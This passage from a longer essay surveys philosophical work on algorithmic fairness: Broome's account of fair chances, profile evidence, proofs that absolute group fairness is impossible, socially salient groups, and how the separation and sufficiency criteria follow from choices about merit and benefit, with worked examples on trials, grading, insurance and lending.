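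Few people would want verdicts or scholarships decided by lottery. Loi and colleagues suggest that a fair rule based on predictions may be feasible, at least for a small number of groups. Such a rule might produce more injustice than the most accurate unfair rule, but less than a lottery.

### Broome on equal claims

John Broome's theory of fairness starts with individuals instead of groups. It holds that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Castro explains in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* that a claim is a reason to give someone a good, based on a duty owed to that person, such as a duty to meet a need or repay a debt of gratitude.

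Suppose two patients have equally strong claims to a hospital's only kidney. The hospital could treat them equally by throwing the kidney away. Passages quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly* make clear that Broome would regard this as perfectly fair, just like paying neither of two creditors. But it would be wrong, because claims ought to be satisfied as well as satisfied equally. The hospital should therefore give the kidney to one of the patients, and a lottery lets it do so while giving them equal chances.

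Broome regards these equal chances as a surrogate for fairness. The lottery does not make the result perfectly fair, since one patient gets a kidney and the other, whose claim was just as strong, gets none. If the claims were unequal, each patient's chance should be proportional to the strength of their claim.

Sune Holm applied this theory to algorithms in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). Computer scientists have proposed several statistical criteria of fairness that usually conflict. Holm argues that they all express the same idea of fairness but differ in what gives someone a claim. For example, if defendants who will not reoffend have equal claims to release, an algorithm should give them equal chances of release. It seems to do this if it makes mistakes about the same proportion of such defendants in every racial group.

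Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. If a decision-maker cannot satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, it is fair to give people with equal claims equal chances.
2. The statistical criteria, applied to the right people and the right good, ensure that those people have equal chances.
3. Satisfying the criteria is therefore fair.

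They reject the second step, because an equal rate for two groups does not give the individuals in them equal chances. The original trial convicts 10 per cent of innocent men and 10 per cent of innocent women. But if the court follows a fixed rule, so that the facts of each case settle the verdict in advance, no innocent person has a 10 per cent chance of conviction, because 750 are certain to be convicted and 6,750 are certain to be acquitted.

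The objection does not depend on fixed rules. Suppose that a procedure uses chance, that there are equal numbers of innocent black women, black men, white women and white men, and that their risks of conviction are as follows:

| | Black | White | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Men | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The risk is the same for women as for men, and the same for black people as for white people. But an innocent black woman faces a 20 per cent risk and an innocent white woman faces none.

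This objection also shows that fair equality of chances is much weaker than Broome's theory. It allows people in the same group to have very different chances, as long as the group averages are equal. Castro and Loi tentatively suggest that a group average might describe the chance of a "statistical individual", such as a man who will repay a loan, as national statistics describe the average American. They admit that much work remains to show that a statistical individual can have claims on behalf of actual people.

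Castro later tried to rescue Broome's approach by asking what would have happened if people had been different. If the world is deterministic, a hospital lottery for a kidney also gives every patient a chance of zero or one, yet we do not usually think that this makes it unfair. It would be unfair if somebody had rigged it for a friend. Castro therefore asks whether the losing patients would have won if they had had friends at the hospital. A similar test for the varied trial is whether a convicted innocent man would have gone free if he had been a woman. We cannot tell this from the conviction rates alone.

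### The risk to innocent defendants

Another account of equal chances comes from the law of evidence. In 1992, police in Minneapolis arrested two brothers, Neng Vue and Lee Vue, after a package of opium arrived at their apartment. At trial, an expert testified that 95 per cent of opium smuggling cases in the area involved people of Hmong ancestry, like the brothers. Hmong people made up only 6 per cent of the population, so on these figures a Hmong resident was nearly 300 times as likely as other residents to be trafficking opium. The jury convicted the brothers, but an appeal court reversed the convictions because the expert had invited the jury to weigh the brothers' racial and cultural background.

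In *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, Di Bello and O'Neil (2020) argue that profile evidence is objectionable even if the statistics are accurate and the jury is unprejudiced. They hold that innocent defendants have a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on comparably serious charges. They call this the right to equal protection and distinguish it from a right to due protection, which limits how high anyone's risk may be, given how burdensome it would be to reduce it.

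To show that due protection is not enough, they imagine a state that sets the size of juries by cost. Guilty people without a college education are more likely to reoffend, so acquitting them by mistake leads to more crime. The state therefore gives defendants without a degree six jurors and gives graduates twelve. Even if six jurors provide reasonable protection, an innocent defendant without a degree could complain that an innocent graduate gets more protection. The state may only be counting costs, without thinking that the graduate's interests matter more.

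The objection to profile evidence then has these steps:

1. If the rules admit profile evidence, prosecutors can use it against defendants who fit the profile but not against those who do not.
2. A rational jury is more likely to convict when there is more evidence of guilt.
3. Innocent defendants who fit the profile therefore face a higher risk of conviction than innocent defendants who do not.
4. Lawmakers can foresee this before any trial takes place.
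5. By admitting the evidence, they infringe the right to equal protection.

Eyewitnesses can also incriminate innocent people, but lawmakers cannot tell in advance which ones. Di Bello and O'Neil argue that juries will not create unequal risks of this kind if they weigh eyewitness evidence correctly.

The varied trial, in which innocent men face a 13.5 per cent risk of conviction and innocent women a 6 per cent risk, violates both equal protection and fair equality of chances. But a court that convicted guilty men more often than guilty women would clearly violate only fair equality of chances, because Di Bello and O'Neil are less confident that guilty people have a right to equal chances of escaping conviction. Equal protection covers any profile that lawmakers can identify in advance, even a genetic variant that nobody notices in everyday life, whereas fair equality of chances covers only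 groups that matter socially.

Di Bello and O'Neil also consider evidence that favours a defendant, such as the fact that college graduates are less likely to commit a certain crime. Admitting this evidence lowers innocent graduates' risk of conviction and, if juries infer nothing from its absence, doesn't raise anyone else's. It still infringes equal protection, because innocent defendants without degrees are then at greater risk than innocent graduates. But Di Bello and O'Neil think the graduates' right to due protection may matter more, in which case the court should admit the evidence even though this is unfair to some defendants. The same reasoning would support keeping the court that convicts 610 innocent people.

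Their idea of risk avoids the difficulty about chances of zero or one, because they assess risk from the standpoint of reasonable lawmakers who do not know the identities of future defendants or the circumstances of their cases. Lawmakers can be impartial if the risks are equal on the information they have, even if every verdict is already determined. This explains how a deterministic trial, like a deterministic lottery, could be fair. Holm's argument still fails, since equal rates for men and women could hide differences that lawmakers know about, as in the example of race and sex.

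### How far the dispute is verbal

Some of these disagreements are only about words. Larry Temkin holds that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others who are equally deserving, a concern he calls comparative fairness. In this sense, both the original and the varied trial produce unfairness, because they imprison some innocent people and free other innocent people. Loi and colleagues would call the same inequality unjust. Cangiotti and Loi mention that one work calls a view of this kind "comparative fairness" and another calls it "egalitarian justice". Broome would say that a lottery for a kidney leaves some unfairness in the result, while Loi and colleagues would say that the lottery is fair but the result is unjust.

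People who separate procedural fairness from distributive justice can still disagree about how to judge a procedure. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, also separates the two, but holds that a computational procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable for different demographic groups. If we apply this standard to convictions, neither trial meets it. In the original trial, 79 per cent of convicted men and 52 per cent of convicted women are guilty. In the varied trial, the figures are 74 and 64 per cent. The change makes the trial unfair according to Loi and colleagues, but it brings the convictions closer to Hinsch's standard.

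If we care only about inequality between equally deserving individuals, the varied trial is no worse than the original, because both convict 750 innocent people and acquit 6,750. Loi and colleagues think the varied trial is worse because its mistakes fall more heavily on one sex. Someone who shares Temkin's concern could agree, but would need a further principle about the prospects of groups.

The difference also affects who can complain. In both trials, the 750 innocent people in prison can complain about their verdicts. The varied trial also acquits 3,460 innocent men, who are no worse off than the innocent women it acquits. If only outcomes matter, these men have no complaint of their own. But Di Bello and O'Neil hold that admitting profile evidence wrongs innocent defendants who fit the profile, even if the jury acquits them. By the same reasoning, the acquitted men could complain that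 the court exposed them to more than twice the risk of wrongful conviction that innocent women faced.

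## Which groups a fair procedure must treat alike

Fair equality of chances requires a court to give equally deserving men and women the same prospects, but it does not require this for people born on odd and even dates. A stricter principle would also cover birth dates, hearing times, lawyers' accents and everything else unrelated to guilt.

Cangiotti and Loi call a procedure absolutely fair if equally deserving people have the same chances in every possible group, where any trait other than merit can define a group. They prove that a court that makes mistakes can almost never meet this standard.

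### The proof

A procedure is deterministic if the facts in place beforehand fix its result. X again stands for all those facts, with X = 1 leading to acquittal and X = 0 to conviction. The proof has six steps:

1. Suppose that the court gives different verdicts to people who are equal in J. In the original trial, for instance, it acquits 6,750 innocent people and convicts 750.
2. Because X fixes every verdict, the 6,750 all have X = 1 and the 750 all have X = 0.
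3. Innocent people with X = 1 are therefore certain of acquittal, and innocent people with X = 0 are certain of conviction. In symbols, E(U | J = 1, X = 1) = 1 and E(U | J = 1, X = 0) = 0.
4. X is not merit, since people equal in merit can have either value.
5. Every trait other than merit is morally arbitrary.
6. X therefore divides people into two arbitrary groups whose equally deserving members have different prospects, so the court is not absolutely fair.

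Step 5 is the only moral assumption. The rest follows from the definitions, whether J stands for innocence, need or effort.

A deterministic court escapes the proof only if it gives everyone with the same J the same verdict. The verdict then depends on J alone, and no way of dividing people up can reveal a difference between equals. With two values of merit and two verdicts, there are exactly four such courts, the same four that produce no undeserved inequality: the court that makes no mistakes, the one that convicts only the innocent, and the two that give everyone the same verdict. (Cangiotti and Loi leave out the court that convicts only the innocent, because they consider only courts that convict the guilty at least as often as the innocent.)

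A deterministic procedure is absolutely fair if and only if it produces no undeserved inequality. Anyone who demands absolute fairness therefore cannot distinguish an unfair procedure from a fair one that produces some unjust outcomes.

The other exception is chance. If the court tosses a coin for each defendant, no earlier fact settles the verdict, so there is no X. Cangiotti and Loi do not count "people whose coin landed heads" as a group, because that describes the procedure's result and not its starting point. They add that the procedure is deterministic if it includes all the physical causes of how the coin lands.

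Randomness alone does not make a procedure fair. Suppose a court convicts people with a probability that rises with the strength of the evidence. Innocent people who look guilty then face a higher risk of conviction than other innocent people, though they are no more guilty. To be absolutely fair, the court must make the probability depend on J alone (here, guilt). A court that does not know who is guilty can only do this by giving everyone the same probability, while a court that does know does not need a lottery.

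### A map of possible courts

Cangiotti and Loi represent every possible court as a point in a square. Courts further to the right convict a larger share of guilty people, and courts higher up convict a larger share of innocent people. The perfect court is in the bottom right corner, and the court that convicts all of the innocent and none of the guilty is in the top left. A court that acquits everyone is in the bottom left, and one that convicts everyone is in the top right.

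On the diagonal between those last two corners, guilt does not affect the chance of conviction. Below it, courts convict the guilty more often than the innocent. The original trial is well below it, at 0.75 across and 0.10 up.

A deterministic court is absolutely fair only if it is in one of the corners, while a lottery with the same odds for everyone can be anywhere on the diagonal. But a court's position does not show how it reaches its verdicts. A court that tosses a fair coin is at the centre of the square. A court that convicts everyone born on an odd date is also at the centre if half of the guilty and half of the innocent were born on odd dates, but it gives an innocent person born on the 3rd no chance of acquittal.

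A court gains nothing from allowing small differences between groups. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, proves a similar result for scores between 0 and 1, such as estimates of how likely defendants are to reoffend. If people who will reoffend must have the same average score in every possible group, then they must all get the same score, because each person can be a group of one. If the averages may differ by up to 0.05, so may the individual scores. The same holds for people who will not reoffend. Verdicts can only be 0 or 1, so two verdicts that differ by at most 0.05 must be the same.

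### Evidence and groups of one

One might deny that X is arbitrary, since it is good evidence of innocence. In the original trial, 92 per cent of people with X = 1 are innocent, compared with 29 per cent with X = 0. Cangiotti and Loi reply that sex could also be evidence, as it is in their invented population, where a larger share of men than women are guilty. Most people would still think it unfair to convict someone for being a man.

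This reply shows that a trait can be evidence of guilt and still be arbitrary, but not that all evidence is arbitrary. A bloodstained shirt seems a better reason to convict someone than his sex, but a theory of merit cannot explain the difference, because neither is itself guilt. A more direct reply is that the proof compares innocent people with one another, and they do not differ in merit. Strong evidence against an innocent man may make it reasonable to convict him, but it does not make him less deserving of acquittal than any other innocent man.

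One might also doubt that a single person should count as a group. Cangiotti and Loi allow this, but the proof does not depend on it, since X divides the innocent into groups of 6,750 and 750. Requiring a minimum group size would not avoid the problem either. Even if each group had to contain half of the innocent defendants, we could put all 750 who will be convicted in one half. The risk of conviction would then be 20 per cent in that half and zero in the other.

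More troubling, we can form these groups only by looking at the court's mistakes. Stewart quotes the computer scientist Michael Kearns and his colleagues, who observe that people could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to those it misclassified. Saying that a court is unfair to the innocent people it convicts adds little to saying that it convicts innocent people.

We could instead count only groups that someone can describe before the trial. This would usually exclude X, which Cangiotti and Loi think is typically too complex for any human to describe. But it would still include people born on odd dates, and a real court is unlikely to convict exactly the same share of innocent people born on odd dates as on even dates.

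### Social salience

Cangiotti and Loi see two ways to respond to their result. We could give up fairness between groups and simply minimise injustice, or we could find another account of which groups matter. They prefer to look for another account.

Loi and colleagues take their definition of a socially salient group from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who calls a group socially salient if perceived membership of it is important to how people interact "across a wide range of social contexts". Race and sex fit this definition because they affect how people treat one another at work, at school and in the street. Since people with odd or even birthdays are not salient groups, a correlation between birthdays and useful evidence need not make a procedure unfair, as long as no salient group gains an advantage.

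The restriction to salient groups blocks step 6 of the proof. X still marks an arbitrary trait, but people outside the court do not normally recognise "people whom this court will convict" as a group.

The restriction also means that we cannot derive fairness from a theory of merit alone. To treat race differently from birthdays, we need the fact that race is socially salient and the moral premise that inequality between salient groups matters, in itself or for some further reason. Loi and colleagues do not offer a foundational argument for this premise. One possible argument is that a trait that affects people in many contexts can disadvantage the same people repeatedly, whereas someone whose birthday counts against him in court is unlikely to be disadvantaged by it again when he applies for a job.

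A group's salience can change. Stewart borrows two examples from the economist Amartya Sen. If size 8 shoes became extremely hard to find, people who wore that size might come to see themselves as a group. The same could happen to people born between nine and ten in the morning if a superstitious ruler restricted their freedom. A court that had always convicted more innocent people from the second group could then become unfair without changing any of its rules or verdicts, because its mistakes would now add to the burdens of people who were already persecuted.

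A more serious difficulty is that considering only salient groups seems to allow some bad treatment. In Kenneth Simons's example, a judge gives an offender a longer sentence because she dislikes his hairdo. This need not disadvantage any salient group. Loi and colleagues can still call the judge unfair, since they regard fair equality of chances as only one requirement of fairness, but they would need another principle to explain why she is unfair.

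### Coins in two rooms

Other philosophers think that unequal prospects for equally deserving people are not unfair even when we can describe the groups in advance. Brian Hedden argues for this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). In his example, people are randomly assigned to room A or room B, and each gets a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to predict as well.

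In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 0.6 chance and 10 have coins with a 0.4 chance. Hedden supposes that the share of coins landing heads in each group exactly matches that group's chance of heads, which gives 10 heads and 10 tails in each room.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that landed tails but were predicted heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
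| Coins that landed heads but were predicted tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fair and so harder to predict. If people deserve a prize only when their coins land heads, and the algorithm gives the prize to those whose coins it predicts will land heads, a deserving person has a 90 per cent chance of getting it in room A and a 60 per cent chance in room B. Yet it seems absurd to call the algorithm unfair to people in room B.

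Loi and colleagues reply that the rooms are not socially salient, so the example does not show that the same gap would be fair between races. Hedden also notes that, unlike race, room membership is not a basis of historical oppression and does not influence people's features or behaviour. But he takes the example to show that equal error rates are not a general requirement of fairness, and by replying this way, Loi and colleagues concede the point. Anyone who defends their reply still has to explain why the gap would become unfair if the rooms were races.

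### Filbert's grade

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, makes a similar objection using the example of a course with two discussion sections. In Section 1, 20 students write papers that deserve an A and 10 write papers that deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher uses the same rubric for everyone. She gives 10 Bs in Section 1, of which 2 are mistakes, and 20 in Section 2, of which 4 are mistakes, so 80 per cent of the Bs are correct in each section. But 10 per cent of the students who deserve an A get a B in Section 1 (2 of 20), compared with 40 per cent in Section 2 (4 of 10).

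Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as an equally deserving student in Section 1. Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to his section:

1. The unequal error rates give Filbert no reason to wish that he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper in the same way.
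2. If an inequality gives people no reason to prefer membership of another group, it does not give them a complaint of procedural unfairness.
3. If no member of a group has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to them.

Long adds that equalising the error rates would mean raising grades in Section 2 or lowering them in Section 1, and sees no fairness-based reason to do either.

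Long puts Filbert's risk at 20 per cent, which is the probability that a paper given a B deserved an A. That figure is correct, but fair equality of chances concerns the probability that a paper deserving an A got a B, which is 10 per cent in one section and 40 per cent in the other. Loi and colleagues would have to reject Long's second step for salient groups, because they compare the prospects of a typical deserving member of each group rather than what would have happened to Filbert if he had belonged to the other group.

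They also reply, as they do to Hedden, that discussion sections are not salient. They rework the example with 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. The grader gives a B to 100 of the 102 Buddhists who deserve an A, but to only 1 of the 201 Muslims who do. This looks much worse than Filbert's case, though perhaps partly because the gap is much larger.

The reply does not cover all of Long's examples, because another one compares men and women, and sex is certainly salient. The organisers of a caving trip want to exclude people over six feet tall, for whom it would be dangerous. They do not know anyone's height, so they exclude everyone whose stride is above a certain length. A man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. But more men than women are tall, and in Long's illustrative figures the rule wrongly excludes 40 of the 80 men who are short enough to go and only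 20 of the 100 women who are.

Loi and colleagues could say that the rule is somewhat unfair to men, but that safety or accuracy outweighs this. Long would deny that the rule is unfair at all. To equalise the error rates, the organisers would have to admit some men while excluding women who were no more likely to be too tall. Long suggests that equal rates appeal to us because we are thinking of a different case, in which the organisers know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough but have to leave 30 of them behind. An equal lottery would be fair in that case. When the organisers do not know who is short enough, they can equalise the rates only by using different thresholds for men and women, which Long thinks would do more harm overall.

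### The grader who misjudges young students

*Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang 2023) raises a different problem, which Loi and colleagues discuss. An algorithm may have a higher error rate for one ethnic group only because it is biased against young people and that group is younger on average. Beigang thinks such an algorithm can still be fair to the ethnic group.

Loi and colleagues adapt the case to a grader who is worse at judging young students' papers. Suppose, for example, that the grader wrongly gives a B to 40 per cent of the young students who deserve an A and to 10 per cent of the older ones. If three quarters of the deserving Buddhists are young but only a quarter of the deserving Muslims are, the error rates are:

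- Buddhists: 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 32.5%
- Muslims: 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5%

Religion makes no difference among students of the same age. Loi and colleagues still think the grader is unfair to Buddhists if the link between age and religion is a robust fact about the society rather than a coincidence in one class.

An example in Beigang's earlier *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* makes this easier to accept. An employer prefers applicants whose parents already work for the company, because such applicants really are more productive. Non-Christian applicants, many of them children of recent immigrants, are less likely to have such parents. The employer has no false beliefs about them, but if jobs should depend on talent and diligence, non-Christians have worse prospects than equally deserving Christians. One can call this unjust without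 calling the employer's prediction biased.

In the grading case, our choice of description may matter little, since correcting the bias against young students would also close the gap between the religions. The choice matters more when the trait that causes the errors is not itself salient. If the grader misread an unusual style of handwriting, the grading would violate fair equality of chances only if that style was more common in some salient group.

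### Intersecting groups

As the earlier example showed, equal averages for each race and each sex can hide a disadvantage for black women. Stewart discusses a lawsuit that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used to introduce the idea of intersectionality. Five black women sued General Motors, which had hired no black women before 1964. When the company later laid people off by seniority, all the black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs. The court would consider discrimination by race or by sex, but not by a combination of the two. It noted that the company had hired women before 1964, and it worried about creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

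Stewart proves that if error rates are equal across every combination of race and sex, they are also equal across races and across sexes, but the reverse does not hold. This seems to be a reason to use the combinations, but the court's worry had some basis. Ten traits with two values each produce 1,024 combinations, which leaves about seven innocent defendants per combination in the original trial. Thirteen such traits produce 8,192 combinations, more than the number of innocent defendants. Many groups would then have one member or none, and the impossibility proof would apply again in practice.

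Small groups also make unfairness hard to detect. If every innocent defendant independently had a 10 per cent risk of conviction, a group of seven would have a 48 per cent chance of no wrongful convictions. Some groups would have none and others would have several, even though every defendant faced the same risk.

Loi and colleagues propose counting a combination of traits only when it is distinctively salient, as "black woman" plausibly is in the United States. They admit that this is "barely a gesture towards a methodology". The proposal leaves open how distinctive a combination has to be and who should decide. It is also unclear whether innocent black women under 25 would count as a group if they faced twice the usual risk of conviction but nobody had yet thought of them as one.

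## What statistical fairness criteria assume about merit

An auditor who has chosen which groups to compare must still decide which of their members are equally deserving. Computer scientists have several statistical measures for auditing decisions, and each corresponds to a different view of merit. Loi and colleagues use the Buddhist and Muslim students from their reply to Long to show how far two of these measures can diverge.

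### Two ways to read the same grades

The example has 606 papers, 303 from each religion. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and the grade it deserves is its true label, whatever grade it gets.

| Buddhists | Deserves an A | Deserves a B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Graded B | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 102 | 201 | 303 |

| Muslims | Deserves an A | Deserves a B | Total |
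|---|---|---|---|
| Graded A | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Graded B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 201 | 102 | 303 |

The rows show how often a grade is correct, which is two thirds of the time for both As and Bs in both religions. The columns show how students with equally good papers are graded. Among students who deserve an A, 2 per cent of the Buddhists and 99.5 per cent of the Muslims get one. Among students who deserve a B, 0.5 per cent of the Buddhists and 98 per cent of the Muslims get an A.

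Two criteria correspond to these two readings. Here D is the decision (the grade), Y is the true label and G is the group.

- Sufficiency: P(Y | D, G) = P(Y | D). Among people who received the same decision, true labels do not depend on group.
- Separation: P(D | Y, G) = P(D | Y). Among people with the same true label, decisions do not depend on group.

The grader satisfies sufficiency exactly but comes nowhere near satisfying separation.

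Loi and colleagues call these grades a significant improvement on an uninformed guess. The grader gets 404 papers right, compared with about 303 for a coin toss. But giving every Buddhist a B and every Muslim an A, without reading any papers, would get 402 right. Sufficiency is therefore compatible with grading almost entirely by religion.

### When both criteria can hold

Suppose another grader correctly grades two thirds of the A papers and two thirds of the B papers within each religious group.

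| | Buddhists | Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| A papers graded A | 68 of 102 (67%) | 134 of 201 (67%) |
| B papers graded A | 67 of 201 (33%) | 34 of 102 (33%) |
| As that are correct | 68 of 135 (50%) | 134 of 168 (80%) |
| Bs that are correct | 134 of 168 (80%) | 68 of 135 (50%) |

This grader also grades 404 papers correctly, but satisfies separation and violates sufficiency. So does the court in the trial example, because it convicts equally guilty men and women at the same rate, but a convicted man is more likely to be guilty than a convicted woman.

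The conflict comes from the difference in how many papers deserve an A. Let p be the share of a group's papers that deserve an A, t the share of those that get one, and f the share of B papers that get an A. The share of As that are correct is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If separation holds, t and f are the same in both groups. When p differs, the share of correct As also differs unless f is 0. Similarly, the share of correct Bs differs unless t is 1. Both criteria can therefore hold only if the grader makes no mistakes or the two groups have the same p. The one exception is a grader who gets every paper wrong, which also satisfies both criteria. When p is the same, any grader who satisfies separation also satisfies sufficiency.

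### Filling in J and U

Loi and colleagues derive both criteria from fair equality of chances, E(U | J, G) = E(U | J), by making different choices of merit and outcome. Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, extend the method to two more criteria. If D and Y can only be 0 or 1, their expected values are simply the probabilities that they are 1, so each derivation is a substitution:

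- Separation: J is the true label and U is the decision, which gives P(D = 1 | Y, G) = P(D = 1 | Y).
- Sufficiency: J is the decision and U is the true label, which gives P(Y = 1 | D, G) = P(Y = 1 | D).
- Statistical parity: J is the same for everyone and U is the decision, which gives P(D = 1 | G) = P(D = 1).
- Conditional statistical parity: J is a set of listed features, L, and U is the decision, which gives P(D = 1 | L, G) = P(D = 1 | L).

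Students want good grades, and the quality of a paper justifies its grade, so fairness in essay grading clearly requires separation, and the original grader is unfair to Buddhists. Defending the grader by citing sufficiency would reverse the relation between benefit and merit, because it would treat having written a good paper as the benefit and getting an A as what makes a student deserve it.

Statistical parity would require equal shares of As for Buddhists and Muslims, although twice as many Muslims wrote A papers. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) criticises the criterion because it can give groups with different levels of merit the same expected outcome. Someone who thinks everyone has an equal claim to the benefit would deny that the groups differ in merit. That view is implausible for grades but not for a vaccine that everyone needs equally.

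Conditional parity depends on who decides which features are legitimate. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2024) gives the amount of credit an applicant requests as a possible legitimate feature in lending. If a bank also listed the applicant's neighbourhood, people from a poor neighbourhood could not use conditional parity to object to a low approval rate there.

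U need not be the decision itself. Baumann and colleagues prove that separation still follows if the decision affects people with different true labels differently, as long as it makes some difference to each and the effects do not depend on group. This matters for loans because, as Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2023) point out in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, a loan harms an applicant who will default. Suppose a loan is worth 10 units to someone who repays and −5 to someone who defaults, and a refusal is worth 0. Among future defaulters, a group that gets more loans is then worse off, but equal prospects still require equal loan rates.

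With this change, statistical parity no longer ensures that groups benefit equally. If a bank lends to 60 per cent of applicants in each of two groups, and 80 per cent of borrowers repay in one but only 50 per cent in the other, the average benefit is 4.2 units in the first group and 1.5 in the second.

### Cash grants, racing and insurance

Loi and colleagues test their method on a city that gives cash grants to keep children in school. They suppose that justice requires giving the grant to all and only the children who would otherwise leave early. The grant is the benefit and leaving early is the true label that justifies it, so fairness requires separation. This means that children who leave early should have had the same chance of a grant whatever their race, and so should children who stay.

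If black children are more likely to leave than white children, separation means that black children without grants will be more likely to leave than white children without grants. This makes it look as if the city has neglected the black children. Loi and colleagues accept this result because violating either criterion is counterintuitive in some way.

A more serious problem is that the grant is supposed to change the true label. Suppose 100 black children and 100 white children would leave school without help, and the city gives grants to 60 of each. The grants keep 30 of the black children and 45 of the white children in school. In the records, 43 per cent of the 70 black children who left had grants, compared with 27 per cent of the 55 white children who left. The city seems to have favoured black children, although equally needy children had equal chances of a grant. To avoid this mistake,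 J must be whether a child would have left without a grant, which nobody can observe for a child who got one.

A good example for sufficiency is harder to find. Loi and colleagues imagine a company that lets amateurs race Formula 1 cars. After each client has driven alone for ten hours, the company estimates their risk of a fatal crash and advises them whether to race. Loi and colleagues suppose that clients who were advised to race deserve to survive, while clients who were warned against it have no comparable claim. They base this loosely on Scanlon's view that people who ignore an adequate warning about hazardous work cannot hold officials liable if the officials took every necessary precaution. Here J is the advice and U is survival, so fairness requires sufficiency.

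This is partly persuasive, because if one man in 1,000 and one woman in 200 died after the company advised them to race, women could complain that the same advice exposed them to five times the risk. But the company could satisfy sufficiency while advising nearly all the women who would have driven safely not to race. Those women would miss the race, which is not counted as a loss in the example. The company can also change what clients deserve by changing its advice. Loi and colleagues admit that they chose this theory of justice to fit the criterion.

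Insurance is a better example. Loi and colleagues cite an argument by Michele Loi and Joachim Baumann that people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, whatever their group. J is the premium and U is what the insurer pays out. If men and women both pay £600 a year, and the insurer expects to pay out £500 for each man and £400 for each woman, women get less for their money. Paying a premium gives people a claim to cover, so the premium is a much less strained choice of J than the company's advice.

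The choice of U is more awkward, because a large payout usually follows a disaster, and a woman whose house has burned down is hardly better off than a neighbour who never claimed. One can reply that customers are buying protection, and expected payouts measure how much they get. But sufficiency compares only people who pay the same premium, so it leaves open whether an insurer may charge one group more because its members are likely to claim more.

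### Can future repayment be merit now?

If a bank uses separation, J is whether an applicant will repay. According to the temporality principle, nobody can deserve a loan today because of payments they will make next year.

One reply is that J need not be desert in the ordinary sense. A bank may have good reason to lend to people who will repay, even if they have not yet done anything to deserve it. This reply works well enough for loans but less well for bail. Yaghini and colleagues point out that applying separation to bail implies that all defendants who would commit a crime if released should go to jail. Since these defendants have not yet committed that crime, the justification would have to be public safety, and other considerations might matter too. Yaghini and colleagues suggest that people may want to consider a defendant's age and family responsibilities.

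Another reply is that Y describes what the applicant is like now. Baumann and Heitz call Y the applicant's "true type", and Baumann and colleagues call it the ability to repay. But repayment also depends on what happens after the loan. Suppose that 100 equally careful people with the same income borrow the same amount, and ten default because they fall ill or lose their jobs. If J is repayment, those ten had less merit all along, and a bank that could foresee their misfortunes and refuse them would be a perfect procedure. If J is carefulness, the bank would create an undeserved inequality by refusing them.

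This suggests using a person's risk, rather than the eventual result, as J. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, defend this idea with the example of drunk driving. The law holds drivers who pose the same risk equally accountable, even though only some of them will crash, because which ones crash is mostly luck.

The example of the drunk driver supports holding people responsible for risks they have created. The driver has already drunk and driven, so this is consistent with the temporality principle. The example gives less support to treating every predicted risk as merit. A bank might predict default from an applicant's postcode, but living there does not create a risk in the way that driving drunk does.

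Heidari and colleagues give another example, which involves an actual prediction. Students on an online course must pass an oral exam, and those who fail have to wait a year to try again. An algorithm predicts whether students will pass from how they have used the course materials, and they use the prediction to help decide when to take the exam. Heidari and colleagues argue that students are responsible for their predicted chances, because these reflect how they have studied, and that the benefit is passing, not the prediction. Students with the same prediction should therefore be equally likely to pass, whatever their race, which is again what sufficiency requires.

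Even here, it would be better to treat studying as the merit and the prediction as a measure of it. Heidari and colleagues suppose that students from different groups study in different ways. If the algorithm measured one of these ways incorrectly, two equally prepared students could get different predictions, and treating the prediction as J would count them as unequal in merit.

The criteria also differ in the data needed to check them. Loi and colleagues note that one can normally check them only once the true labels are available. A bank can then see how many of its borrowers repaid, which is enough to check the half of sufficiency that concerns accepted applicants. To check separation, it would also have to know how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

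### Choosing a criterion for a bank

Baumann and Heitz turn the derivations into a procedure for designing a decision rule, which has roughly these steps:

1. Define the benefit or harm that the decisions distribute.
2. Define the groups to compare.
3. Decide what, if anything, justifies unequal benefits, and which values of this J matter for fairness.
4. Find the statistical criterion that follows from these choices.
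5. Find the rule that best serves the decision-maker's goals while meeting the criterion.
6. Decide whether to accept partial fulfilment of the criterion in order to reduce its cost.

Baumann and Heitz added the second part of step 3 to fair equality of chances. If only applicants who would repay have a claim to a loan, one may require equal approval rates across groups among those applicants and ignore those who would default. This requirement is half of the separation criterion, and computer scientists call it equality of opportunity or true positive rate parity.

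Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a bank for loans. Of these, 600 men and 200 women have strong credit files, and the rest have weak ones. Applicants with strong files have an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and those with weak files have a 40 per cent chance. The bank gains £300 from each repaid loan and loses £300 on each default, so on average it gains £180 from a loan to an applicant with a strong file and loses £60 on a loan to one with a weak file.

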